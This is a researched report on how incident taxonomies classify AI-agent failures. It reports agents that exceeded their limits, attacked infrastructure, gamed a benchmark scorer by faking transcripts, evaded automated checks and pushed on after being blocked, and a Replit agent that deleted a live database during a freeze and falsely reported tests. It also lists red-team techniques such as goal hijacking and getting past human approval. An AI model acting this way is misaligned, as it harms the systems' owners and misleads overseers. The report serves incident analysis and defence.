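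That explanation comes from OpenAI alone, since METR's agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. It is plausible and unflattering to the company, but no outsider has checked it.

The evidence about the test itself is stronger, because the two reports agree on its role. OpenAI found that 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also removed its product safeguards to measure what the models could do. When it later reran the test with the instructions and software from its products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons.

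OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal package server as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the known route and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

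Deepwatch's table includes the weakness in the package server because the agents exploited it, but it has no row for the impossible tasks, the rewards in training, the missing safeguards or the decision to let the June run continue. None of these is something an adversary did. They may be the most useful facts in the case for anyone who wants to prevent a repeat at another AI company.

### Seven hundred agents under one name

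Deepwatch's intrusion set is a single "Agent", but METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. No single agent planned the whole attack. The agent that found working Hugging Face credentials had taken up a request posted by another agent. The same agent also devised the malicious dataset, but a different one was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's machines. One coordinator had organised much of the earlier work on fooling the scorer and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, but it was not one of the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face.

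Agents also pressured one another. Some experiments on the scorer were likely to ruin the chances of the agent that ran them, and recruiters urged reluctant volunteers to keep their promises for the good of the group. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR's analysis agents tagged, 25 had acted at least partly on an assignment from another agent. METR says agents may have taken such messages as instructions, and one researcher pointed out that agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings.

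A message from another agent comes from outside the agent that reads it, so an agent that joined because of one looks partly manipulated. But if the 700 agents are treated as one group, no outsider manipulated it. The cause therefore depends on whether the analyst is classifying an agent or the whole event, and that choice also affects any count of failures. An analyst who records a single intrusion set has classified the whole event without anyone having considered the choice.

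The evidence left by the attack also gave a misleading impression of who had carried it out. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, analysed 510 files that the agents had left in two public repositories. It described "an actor with immense capability but with limited memory and no coherent strategy". The tools had repeated the same work several times and guessed filenames that they could have found in a directory listing. HiddenLayer offered several possible explanations, including many copies of a model running in parallel, but said it could not determine from the files which was right. METR's records support the parallel-copies explanation. Hundreds of agents were working at once, each with only part of the information.

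### When the name of a tactic supplies a motive

Deepwatch placed one of its rows under the tactic Defense Evasion, with the technique Impair Defenses. It wrote that the agent generated over 17,000 log entries, mixing real actions with harmless decoys "to overwhelm automated telemetry and confuse human responders". Deepwatch is therefore claiming that the agent meant to mislead investigators, which is more worrying than an agent leaving confusing logs by accident.

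The idea of decoys goes back to Hugging Face's first disclosure, which mentioned separating "genuine impact from decoy activity" in the log, at a time when the company thought it was dealing with an ordinary attacker. Later evidence suggests that much of the noise could have been accidental. Fortune (2026) reported Hugging Face's finding that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Elastic noted that agents had retried actions that had already succeeded, as parallel workers or an agent that had lost its context might do. A log full of failures and duplicates would confuse responders even if nobody intended it to.

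METR looked for concealment, and its findings support part of Deepwatch's claim. Agents very often reasoned about getting past automated checks at both companies. They also worked hard to fake their own transcripts, about 7 per cent of which contained small successful fakes, but their stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer. METR found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people. The clearest was an agent that submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. So the agents did evade defences, but there is little evidence that they flooded the logs to confuse human responders. METR could have missed such evidence because it relied heavily on AI analysts.

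By the time Deepwatch used Defense Evasion, MITRE had already split it into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* reports a presentation in which MITRE's Cat Self explained that attackers evade defences throughout an operation, and that doing so isn't a goal in itself. The new tactics are more precise, which helps when the analyst knows the goal. An analyst who doesn't know it now has to choose between two specific purposes instead of using one vague one, and either could be wrong.

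### Why coding it as an attack was reasonable

On 16 July Hugging Face could not have known that a test had gone wrong. Even OpenAI, which had the agents on its own computers, did not connect them to the intrusion until 20 July. HiddenLayer examined the agents' tools, found nothing to distinguish them from those of "an actor with much broader aims", and said its evidence could not show intent or motive. A victim that waited to establish the cause before responding would have left the intruder in its systems.

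Treating it as an attack also led to the right response. Hugging Face would have needed to close the entry route, replace credentials and rebuild servers whoever was responsible. SANS's *SEC536*, a course on testing the security of AI systems, notes that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell stray benchmark code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Knowing more about the agents' motives might have made the company less anxious, but it would not have made that code safe to leave in place.

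Elastic's coding was useful beyond this one victim. It linked the stages of the intrusion to dozens of detection rules that Elastic's customers could switch on, such as alerts for a data-processing program that suddenly opens a command line, or for an account that reads many stored secrets in quick succession. These rules work because they don't depend on motive, so they would catch the same behaviour from a criminal, a spy or another company's runaway test. OpenAI expects hostile groups to adopt teams of agents like these, and its report compares the agents' behaviour to that of "traditional threat actors". A defender preparing for such groups can learn a lot from the techniques in this case.

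This defence is strongest for Hugging Face in mid-July and weaker for the firms that classified the event afterwards. By then they knew that the agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been running a test and had reduced the models' safeguards. They could not have known what METR would find in August, but they could have recorded that no human had directed the intrusion. Some clues had been in the victim's logs from the start. Elastic mentions that the agents' searches included benchmark-related terms, which revealed their goal. Those terms would not have established the cause, since a person might also send an agent to steal test answers, but they would have justified marking the motive as uncertain.

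### Which losses another field would repair

Extra fields attached to the incident could hold most of what the codes left out. The evidence to fill them is hard to get, and some of it arrives late or never.

| What the coding omits | A field that could hold it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where the goal came from | Who directed the action: operator, user, outsider, nobody or unknown | The operator, once somebody has traced the agents |
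| What the agents believed | Beliefs that affected the harm, with the supporting reasoning | Whoever holds the transcripts |
| What they were told and allowed to do | The assigned task, permitted targets and stated limits | The operator |
| How training and scoring shaped them | Suspected causes in training, and how well established they are | The developer |
| What the organisation's set-up contributed | Safeguards in force, faults in the task and earlier warnings | The operator, which may be reluctant to share it |
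| How responsibility was spread | Number of agents, their roles and how they communicated | Whoever holds the messages and transcripts |

The fields for direction and permission are easy to fill in and would have helped most in this case. An entry of "nobody" under direction would have immediately distinguished OpenAI's agents from a threat group, and it matches the category of uninstructed action in the US guidance of October 2026. Set-up would also be easy to record if the operator cooperates. Beliefs take longer to establish. METR needed three visits and about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied, to reach findings that it still calls preliminary. The technology news site The Decoder reported METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months, including work on whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour.

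Two losses would remain even with all of these fields. One comes from timing. During an intrusion the victim does not have the evidence, so most of the table should be marked "unknown", and somebody has to come back and change it. OpenAI acknowledges a related problem in its report, that agents' behaviour can take forms that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The company plans to bring its safety, security and alignment teams into a single response process, which should at least connect the people who hold different pieces of the evidence.

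The other loss comes from ATT&CK's structure. It links each technique to a tactic, so an analyst cannot record what an agent did without also suggesting why. Analysts could use a separate field to mark that purpose as confirmed, inferred or unknown. Deepwatch would then have marked its row on decoys "inferred", and readers would have known to look for evidence before concluding that the agents meant to confuse anyone.

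## What do accident and failure-mode taxonomies record instead, and what do they miss?

Engineers and psychologists were analysing harm that no attacker caused long before AI agents existed. Their methods capture much of what attacker taxonomies left out of the Hugging Face case, especially faults in the set-up, but can make an agent's deliberate act look like a malfunction.

### Failure modes and their effects

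In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part of a design could fail and work out what would follow, usually before anything has gone wrong. The US Department of Defense standard *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines a failure mode as "the manner by which a failure is observed". The cause is the process or defect behind it, and the effects are its consequences for the part itself, for the next level up, and for the whole system. Analysts rank each mode by how severe its consequences could be and how often it occurs.

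Suppose analysts had done this for the file-tidying agent before it deleted the customer database. The failure mode would be "agent deletes live records". Its effects might range from lost records to a broken website to a company that can't trade, and its causes might include a mislabelled server. If there were no backup, the analysts would also flag the agent's permission to delete as a single failure point, because nothing else would make up for a wrong decision. The ATT&CK code for the same event, Data Destruction, doesn't include the agent's role, the effects, the causes or the single failure point.

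FMEA also separates the mode from the cause, so the four versions of the deletion could share a mode and still be distinguished by cause. But the causes the standard lists are physical and chemical processes, design and quality defects, misapplied parts, and a catch-all for "other processes". The standard was written for hardware, which has no aims, and it excluded software.

They also moved damage caused by hostile weapons into a separate procedure. That works for designers, who imagine both the failures and the attacks. Before choosing a procedure, someone investigating a missing database would have to know whether a failure or an attack had caused the loss.

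### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason classified errors by what a person was trying to do. In 1990 he defined an error as a planned sequence of activities that "fails to achieve its intended outcome" for reasons other than chance, as quoted in the University of New Mexico's training course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*. In a slip, people do something they didn't mean to do. In a lapse, they forget something. In a mistake, they follow the plan exactly, but the plan is wrong. Mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and lapses and can go unnoticed for long periods, according to a passage from Reason that the Flight Safety Foundation reproduces.

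Violations are a separate category from errors. According to *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants*, a study of South Korean accidents, Britain's Health and Safety Executive also treats errors as unintentional and violations as intentional. The person intends to break the rule, which is different from intending the harm. *The Influence of Human-Organizational Factors on Falling Accidents From Historical Text Data* gives the example of construction workers who deliberately climb without proper protective equipment, though they presumably don't want to fall.

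Any of these could have led to the deleted database:

- Slip: the agent meant to delete the test copy but put the live server's name in the command.
- Lapse: the agent lost track of an earlier instruction to leave that server alone.
- Mistake: the agent concluded that the live server was the test copy, then deleted exactly what it meant to delete.
- Violation: the agent knew the rule against deleting live data and went ahead anyway.

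These distinctions have practical uses. A confirmation prompt such as "Delete the server named production?" might catch a slip, but an agent that had mistaken the server for a test copy could confirm the deletion.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) partly to explain accidents in which no component breaks. In STAMP, a controller is a person, organisation or piece of software that gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller decides what to do using its own model of the process's state. Accidents happen when the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, for example because feedback was late or a controller's model was out of date. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human oversight of AI, similarly observes that interactions among controllers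 can cause accidents even when every component works as designed.

In the version where the agent deleted the database to pass an automatic check on free space, the check measured the space correctly and the database executed a command from an authorised account. An FMEA analyst looking for a faulty part might find only the agent. A STAMP analyst would start with the company's requirement that nobody delete live data without approval, and look for what enforced it. Only the agent's instructions did, so the company was relying on the agent to control itself.

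### Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures

Microsoft's AI Red Team published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025. Bryan, Severi and colleagues call their method a failure mode and effects analysis. They drew on tests of Microsoft's own agents, reviews by colleagues and interviews with outside developers. The team had also worked on an earlier attacker taxonomy, the forerunner of ATLAS (Microsoft, 2025).

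The taxonomy has 27 failure modes, 16 under security and 11 under safety. In a security failure, the agent system loses confidentiality, availability or integrity. Safety failures affect the responsible use of AI and typically harm users or society. The taxonomy also separates modes that are unique to agents from those already seen in other AI systems.

The split between security and safety doesn't match the split between attacks and accidents. Excessive agency is a security failure, but Bryan and colleagues illustrate it with a case that involves no attacker. A manager asks an agent for advice about a struggling employee, and the agent decides to dismiss the employee and does so through the personnel system.

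Two of Bryan and colleagues' other examples are database deletions, and they classify both under safety. In the first, which they call misinterpretation of instructions, a user discussing a single record tells an agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. In the second, which they call prioritisation leading to user safety issues, an agent has to add new entries to a database that is running out of space, so it deletes all the existing ones. An analyst who records only "safety", and not the individual mode, can't tell a misunderstanding from an agent that put its task ahead of everything else.

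Bryan and colleagues treat agent misalignment as an effect of failure that can arise either benignly, through flawed data or models, or through an attack. They list it as a potential effect of all six security failure modes unique to agents, each of which involves an attacker. They don't list it for the agent that emptied its database to make room, where the effects are harm to users and loss of trust. An analyst who searched these entries for "misalignment" would therefore find the attacks but miss that agent.

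### What a year of red-teaming added

Microsoft revised the taxonomy in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the first version was largely forward-looking, while the second draws on 12 months of tests against deployed agents. It has seven new failure modes:

- Agentic supply chain compromise: a plug-in, prompt template or other outside component contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour.
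- Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal.
- Inter-agent trust escalation: a compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions to the agent coordinating the work.
- Visual attacks on computer-use agents: images or screen elements carry instructions that people don't notice.
- Session context contamination: an adversary plants data early in a session to bias later steps.
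- Abuse of plug-ins and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.
- Capability disclosure: an agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it needs human approval.

The red team got past human approval more consistently than any other safeguard, sometimes by wearing people down with repeated requests or by splitting a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. Several attacks needed no human involvement after someone started the agent. Capability disclosure enabled many of the most damaging attacks, and testers often got the information just by asking.

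These findings are useful, but they are limited by their reliance on red teaming. Red teamers play the attacker, so a year of their work will produce many more examples of attacks than of agents deleting data during ordinary use. All seven additions describe an attack or something that helps an attacker. They include goal hijacking, in which an outsider changes an agent's goal, but not cases where an agent arrives at a harmful goal on its own. The revision therefore made the failure-mode taxonomy more like ATLAS.

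### MAST and failures between agents

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which they developed from records of agents at work. Six human experts examined seven popular multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. They checked whether they labelled the same failures alike and refined the categories as they went, reaching strong agreement (a kappa of 0.88). The team then built an AI judge to label more records. The collection now has 1,642 records, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor*.

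MAST's 14 failure modes fall into three groups: system design issues (originally "specification issues"), inter-agent misalignment, and task verification. Misalignment here means that agents fail to work together, for example when one ignores another's input or withholds information. A high count in this group doesn't mean many agents pursued aims their developers didn't want.

Coders can agree closely on categories that don't separate causes. *LumiMAS* (2025), a paper on monitoring groups of agents, matched direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and hallucination to the same MAST category, task derailment, in which agents drift from their goal. Two coders could therefore agree that a team of agents had been derailed without knowing whether an attacker had caused it.

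MAST also reflects the systems it was based on, in which agents share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a taxonomy for agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some of its failure modes have no counterpart in MAST, and some of MAST's, such as a conversation that restarts and loses its history, don't arise when each agent has its own record.

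### The deletion at Replit

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people building software businesses, was using the agent to make an app and had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. SaaStr later wrote that the deletion came after more than 100 hours of work and that the database held records of 1,206 executives and over 1,196 companies.

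The agent had also misreported its work. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's complaint that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and lying about a software test. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible, but the restore function worked.

Most of this account comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The deletion is well established, since Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had confirmed it and called it unacceptable. The claims about lying have less support.

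Data Destruction would describe only the deletion. Microsoft's taxonomy and STAMP both recover more of what happened.

| What happened | Nearest mode in Microsoft's taxonomy | What a STAMP analyst would find |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Insufficient isolation | Development work and live data shared one database |
| It changed things during the freeze | Excessive agency | Nothing enforced the freeze |
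| It reported that tests had passed | Hallucinations | The user relied on the agent for feedback about its own work |
| It said that restoring was impossible | Hallucinations | The agent lacked the documentation on backups |

A company can use Microsoft's failure modes to name separate design weaknesses and then look for them in its other agents. The excessive agency mode fits Lemkin's case only loosely, because Bryan and colleagues blame excessive agency on insufficient direction, and Lemkin had given plenty.

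STAMP captures more about why the controls failed. Lemkin hadn't realised that the preview and the live app used the same database, so one controller had the wrong model of the system. Nothing enforced the freeze, and the agent broke it again on 20 July, seconds after Lemkin had posted that such freezes were unenforceable. False test reports had also misled him about the app. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes Lemkin explaining that this came out when a batch-processing job failed, which was feedback that didn't come from the agent's own reports.

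Replit addressed several of these faults. It announced separate databases for development and live use, better restore functions, agent access to Replit's documentation, and a mode for planning without changing the code. Replit now gives each published app its own live database. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

### When a deception looks like a malfunction

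Both of the agent's false statements count as hallucinations in Microsoft's taxonomy, because that category covers any incorrect information an agent presents as fact. They may have had different causes. The agent may well not have known that the restore function covered database changes. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide clearly said so, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to the internal documentation.

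The test reports are harder to explain that way, because the agent would have had the results if it had run the tests. It might have written a plausible report without running them, or it might have known that they had failed and reported the opposite. The second would be deception, but the published evidence doesn't establish which happened. A STAMP analyst could investigate why the reports were false, but could also identify the broken feedback and recommend an independent check without knowing the reason.

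Incident databases have recorded the case in conflicting ways. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, an automated classifier labelled the intent "Unintentional" and the risk "Lack of capability or robustness", although the page's own description mentions fabricated test results. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), also AI-generated, states that the agent fabricated data "to cover up the error", which implies a purpose. A reader could therefore miss a deception in the first entry or mistake an invented test result for one in the second.

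Failure-mode methods can also underestimate the risk from an agent that adapts. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, both will fail together once in 10,000. That rate is reassuring for a hazard like a worn valve, but an agent that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of getting past both safeguards at least once (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). If it can beat them one at a time, with 500 attempts at each, its chance rises to about 99 per cent.

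Even that calculation assumes that the agent learns nothing from its failures. OpenAI's agents got back on the internet a day after the company blocked their known route and resumed testing. A list of failure modes could record this as the same fault happening twice, but it was more worrying than that because the agents had a goal and kept looking for ways to reach it.

### Does "violation" solve the problem?

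Reason's category of "violation" fits an agent that knowingly crosses a limit better than "malfunction" does. Replit's agent committed a violation if it knew about the freeze and changed the app anyway. But Reason devised the category for people, and it assumes someone who knows the rule and chooses to break it.

For an agent, that condition can mean in practice that the rule is in the material the model is working from and that the agent's reasoning or actions show it took the rule into account. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face meet this condition, because their reasoning acknowledged the limits they went on to break. "Violation" describes their behaviour well, whether or not a model knows things as a person does.

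The test is much harder to apply to the Replit case. There was certainly a rule, and Lemkin repeated it. SaaStr mentions eleven warnings in capital letters against changing code, although The Register quotes Lemkin on the eleven warnings just after describing a database of 4,000 invented people, so they may have been about fake data. But an instruction given early in a long project can drop out of the text the model is working from, and breaking it then would be closer to a lapse.

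Afterwards the agent admitted violating explicit instructions and said it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. That confession is weak evidence, because a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its output, a failure that Syed and colleagues list as "post-hoc rationalisation". Lemkin later told Fortune that all AIs "lie", and regretted not having challenged the agent's account of the deletion. The agent's reasoning from just before the deletion would be better evidence than the explanation it wrote when Lemkin demanded one.

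Even with that evidence, the label "violation" would not show whether the agent tried to hide what it had done. A worker who skips a safety check has committed a violation whether they admit it or forge the record. An investigator needs to know which happened before trusting anything else the worker, or the agent, reported, because forgery makes the records unreliable.

A violation also requires a rule, but an agent can take a harmful shortcut that nobody thought to forbid. Syed and colleagues classify such shortcuts as specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies a measure of success while defeating its purpose. Their example is an agent that marks a task complete without solving it, much as Replit's agent reportedly claimed that its tests had passed. They list specification gaming as an alignment failure but put deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's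 aims, under transparency. An analyst looking for agents that misled people would therefore have to check both headings.

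## How do incident databases record cause and intent?

The AI Incident Database's classifier labelled the Replit deletion unintentional, but the loss of the customer database would qualify as an incident whatever the cause. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The definition requires neither an attacker nor a malfunction.

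Near misses are less likely to qualify. Atherton and McGregor usually exclude events that a built-in safeguard stopped as designed, so they would probably leave out the deletion if the agent's lack of permission had blocked it.

For each incident, editors name the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Hugging Face intrusion lists OpenAI both as the alleged developer and deployer and as a harmed party. The Diamond Model couldn't show this double role.

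Incident databases handle attackers less well. Atherton and McGregor put attackers in the deployer field, because they define a deployer as anyone who operated, authorised or intentionally used the system. If a planted web page had caused the deletion, the field could list both the company that installed the agent and the outsider who hijacked it, without showing which of them wanted the data deleted.

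None of these basic fields records a cause. The guide describes misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways to look at an incident, and advises editors to leave their own interpretation of intent out of the description. This suits a database that records allegations without ruling on them, but it means very different events can be grouped together. Atherton (2026) sorted 148 new entries by theme in *AI Incident Roundup* and put 11 under "Agentic systems, cybersecurity, and operational misuse". The group includes the Hugging Face intrusion, a ransomware attack driven by a language model, hidden instructions in a Brazilian court petition, and an OpenClaw agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta director's emails despite commands to stop. Atherton presents the groups as editorial, not as measures of how often each kind of harm occurs.

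### Three taxonomies for the same incidents

The AI Incident Database includes three taxonomies added by outside contributors, who remain responsible for them, according to its *List of taxonomies*. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that nobody had applied any of the three to the whole database. They think having several taxonomies is useful because each addresses a different question.

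The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed its taxonomy around harm. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* lists the taxonomy's fields. One records whether people intentionally developed or deployed the AI to do the harm and, if so, whether the harm that occurred was the one they expected. Others record whether the AI's behaviour can be clearly linked to the harm, how much human oversight the AI had, whether it was interacting with another AI, and whether the event happened during a developer's test.

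Those last fields would have recorded facts about the Hugging Face intrusion that Deepwatch's list of techniques left out. They don't fit the case perfectly, because CSET has separate fields for tests in controlled and operational conditions, and OpenAI's test began in controlled conditions but spread beyond them into operational ones. CSET also discontinued its annotation work too early to code the case. It says its staff annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024.

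The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) is about technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, describe how an annotator applies it:

1. Read the system's goal from the news reports. A goal here is the use people put the system to, such as translation.
2. Look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal.
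3. Use those incidents and expert knowledge to infer the likely technology.
4. Infer the likely technical causes in the same way, and mark each label "known" or "potential".

In the first 41 incidents, annotators marked 49 per cent of their labels as known and 51 per cent as potential. These figures include labels for goals, which are nearly always known, so the share of known causes was probably lower. Marking guesses as guesses is a strength of this scheme. Its reliance on earlier incidents is riskier, because annotators may mistake an unusual cause for a familiar one. If every previous agent that deleted files had done so by mistake, an annotator with little technical detail would tend to infer another mistake. By 2024 the database had GMF labels for 188 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

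The third taxonomy comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 1,725 risks drawn from 74 existing frameworks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) classifies the cause of each risk by assigning exactly one value for entity (human, AI or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). The scheme was made to sort predicted risks, but an automated classifier has since applied it to 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

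| Scheme | Where an attacker appears | The AI's own part | How it shows uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database's basic fields | Among the deployers | The systems involved and a short description | Words such as "reportedly", and editors' notes |
| CSET | Only through the question on whether people built or deployed the AI to do harm | Its link to the harm and its level of autonomy | "Maybe" and "unclear" |
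| GMF | No dedicated field | Technical causes of failure | "Known" or "potential" |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Entity "human" with intent "intentional" | Entity "AI" | "Other" |

The MIT fields look closest to what an investigator of an agent failure needs, since they record who caused the harm and whether it was intentional. But the entity field takes a single value, which is awkward when an outsider plants instructions and an agent acts on them. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from humans and AI interacting, and their current definition of "other" covers such cases. An analyst who chose "other" would avoid naming the wrong culprit, but would not record that there was an attacker.

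### What "intentional" means when the actor is an AI

In the MIT taxonomy, harm is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The definition doesn't specify whose goal it was or who expected the outcome. This hardly matters when a scammer clones somebody's voice, because the scammer had the goal and expected the result. When an AI agent causes the harm, "intentional" could mean at least three things:

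- Designed: people built or used the agent to do the harm.
- Aimed at: the harm was what the agent was trying to achieve.
- Foreseen and accepted: the agent expected the harm and went ahead, whether or not the harm was its aim.

CSET's field uses the first meaning. MIT's wording is closest to the third, but its example of intentional harm, an AI that somebody has programmed to deceive, fits the first. How an analyst would code the deleted database depends on which meaning they use.

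| Cause of the deletion | Designed? | Aimed at? | Foreseen and accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes, the user wanted the data gone | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | No, an outsider hijacked an ordinary agent | Yes, the agent had adopted the planted instruction | Yes |
| Misalignment | No | No, it wanted free space | Yes |
| Error | No | No | No, it expected to lose a test copy |

One, two or three of the four deletions therefore count as intentional, depending on what "intentional" means. An analyst could tell the four cases apart by answering the three questions separately, but not by using any single intent field.

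Even three fields would not separate the causes in some variants of this case. If the planted web page had told the agent that the live database was a test copy, all three answers would be "no", as they are for an honest error. If a misaligned agent had wanted to destroy the data as an end in itself, the answers would match those for manipulation. Investigators would still need to record who, if anyone, directed the action.

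None of the three meanings of intent separates recklessness from accident. An agent might see "production" in a server's name, carry on without checking, and destroy live data. If it didn't aim or expect to do so, and nobody had designed it to, its failure would be classed as "unintentional", just like that of an agent that had no warning.

The Hugging Face intrusion is just as ambiguous. It was unintentional in the first two senses, since OpenAI hadn't designed it and the agents were mainly targeting the scorer. It was intentional in the third sense, because many agents knew they were exceeding their limits.

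This ambiguity affects the published counts. Of the 988 coded incidents, the classifier listed the entity as AI in 699, human in 281 and "other" in 8. It coded 416 incidents as intentional. At most 289 of these had a human or "other" entity, so at least 127 were coded as both caused by an AI and intentional.

Some of those 127 could be frauds in which a person wanted the money and the classifier treated the AI-generated video as the cause, so the 127 can't be treated as cases of AI systems that meant harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository now tags about half of reported incidents as intentional, and it lists deepfake video generation as the most common purpose of the systems involved. Its *AI Incident Tracker* reports a rise since 2021 in both intentional incidents and the share attributed to humans. The rise in intentional incidents probably reflects more people using AI to deceive others.

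MIT's separate taxonomy of risk domains distinguishes the four causes better, although Sidhu and colleagues class it as a taxonomy of harms. It has categories for malicious use, attacks on AI systems, AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, and lack of capability or robustness, which correspond roughly to misuse, manipulation, misalignment and error.

Yet the classifier has hardly used the misalignment category. Of the 261 incidents it placed in the domain for AI safety and failures, 253 are under lack of capability or robustness. This leaves about eight for the rest of the domain, including AI systems pursuing their own goals. Misalignment may have been rare among the classified incidents, many of which happened before agents were in wide use. The classifier may also put misaligned agents under capability, where it put Replit's agent. The totals are compatible with either explanation.

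### Malfunction, use and the OECD

The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework is meant to give governments and companies a shared way to report AI incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it defines an incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to certain kinds of harm. This definition doesn't require an attacker, but it excludes near misses because the harm must have occurred.

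The categories development, use and malfunction don't separate causes in the way an investigator needs. If a user orders an agent to destroy data, the cause is plainly use. But an agent that destroys data to pass a check may be malfunctioning, or it may be working exactly as its training shaped it. An agent that obeys instructions planted in a web page could come under use or malfunction.

The OECD's news monitor, which applies the same definition automatically, shows the difficulty. Three of its entries covering the Hugging Face intrusion describe the cause differently. On 21 July 2026, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the intrusion to the AI system's "malfunction". Four days later, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) attributed it to "malfunction and unauthorized use". In September, *OpenAI AI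 Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), which also covered agents taking over a programming site, referred to "malfunction and misuse".

The September wording may partly reflect the extra event. The two July records, however, are about the same intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents used other people's computers without permission, but nobody used the agents themselves without permission. "Unauthorized use" could describe either situation, so a reader could easily think an outsider had hijacked the agents.

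### A security scheme with room for error

VERIS, the scheme behind Verizon's annual reports on data breaches, was designed for computer security but doesn't assume there was an attacker. An analyst records the actor, the action, the asset affected, and which attribute of the asset was harmed, such as its confidentiality or availability. Error is one kind of action, alongside hacking and misuse. If an employee deletes the wrong database, the analyst can therefore record the incident in full without treating the employee as hostile.

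VERIS also records the actor's motive separately from the action. An analyst can therefore record a deletion and leave the motive unknown until someone investigates, which isn't possible with ATT&CK.

AI agents are hard to record in VERIS, starting with the actor field, which classifies actors by their relationship to the victim as external, internal or partner. A company's own agent works from inside the company, so one analyst might call it an internal actor, while another might treat it as a tool and name the employee who set it up as the actor.

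Whether the agent counts as an actor or a tool can also change which action is recorded. In VERIS, misuse means abusing legitimate access, which is broader than a user directing an agent to do harm. Deleting live data to pass a storage check fits misuse well if the agent is an actor, but if it is only a tool, the deletion looks like an error by the person who gave it too much access. The agent's relationship to the victim can also vary within one event. OpenAI's agents were outsiders when they broke into Hugging Face but insiders when they took over OpenAI's package server.

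VERIS therefore shows that assuming an attacker, as ATT&CK and ATLAS do, is a design choice. A security team could record agent errors with a similar scheme today, but it would have to add a rule for when an agent counts as an actor and a way to distinguish an agent that knowingly broke a limit from a person who did.

### How far coders agree

There is little published evidence on whether people code cause and intent consistently. Slattery and colleagues say they haven't formally tested whether independent users can apply their taxonomy reliably.

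In a later test for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently coded ten incidents using five schemes, then discussed their differences and settled on agreed labels. Before the discussion, their agreement had a kappa of 0.56 for risk level under the EU's AI Act but only 0.31 for harm severity. On the causal taxonomy, all the language models tested matched the agreed labels more often than the two reviewers had originally matched each other.

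That result is encouraging for automated coding, but it is weaker evidence about intent than it seems. The causal score combines entity, intent and timing, and timing is usually easy because 97 per cent of the 988 incidents in the database are coded as happening after deployment. A coder could therefore score well overall while coding intent poorly. The reviewers and the models also read the same reports, and the reviewers were told not to use outside knowledge, so they could all agree on a wrong cause if a report gave one.

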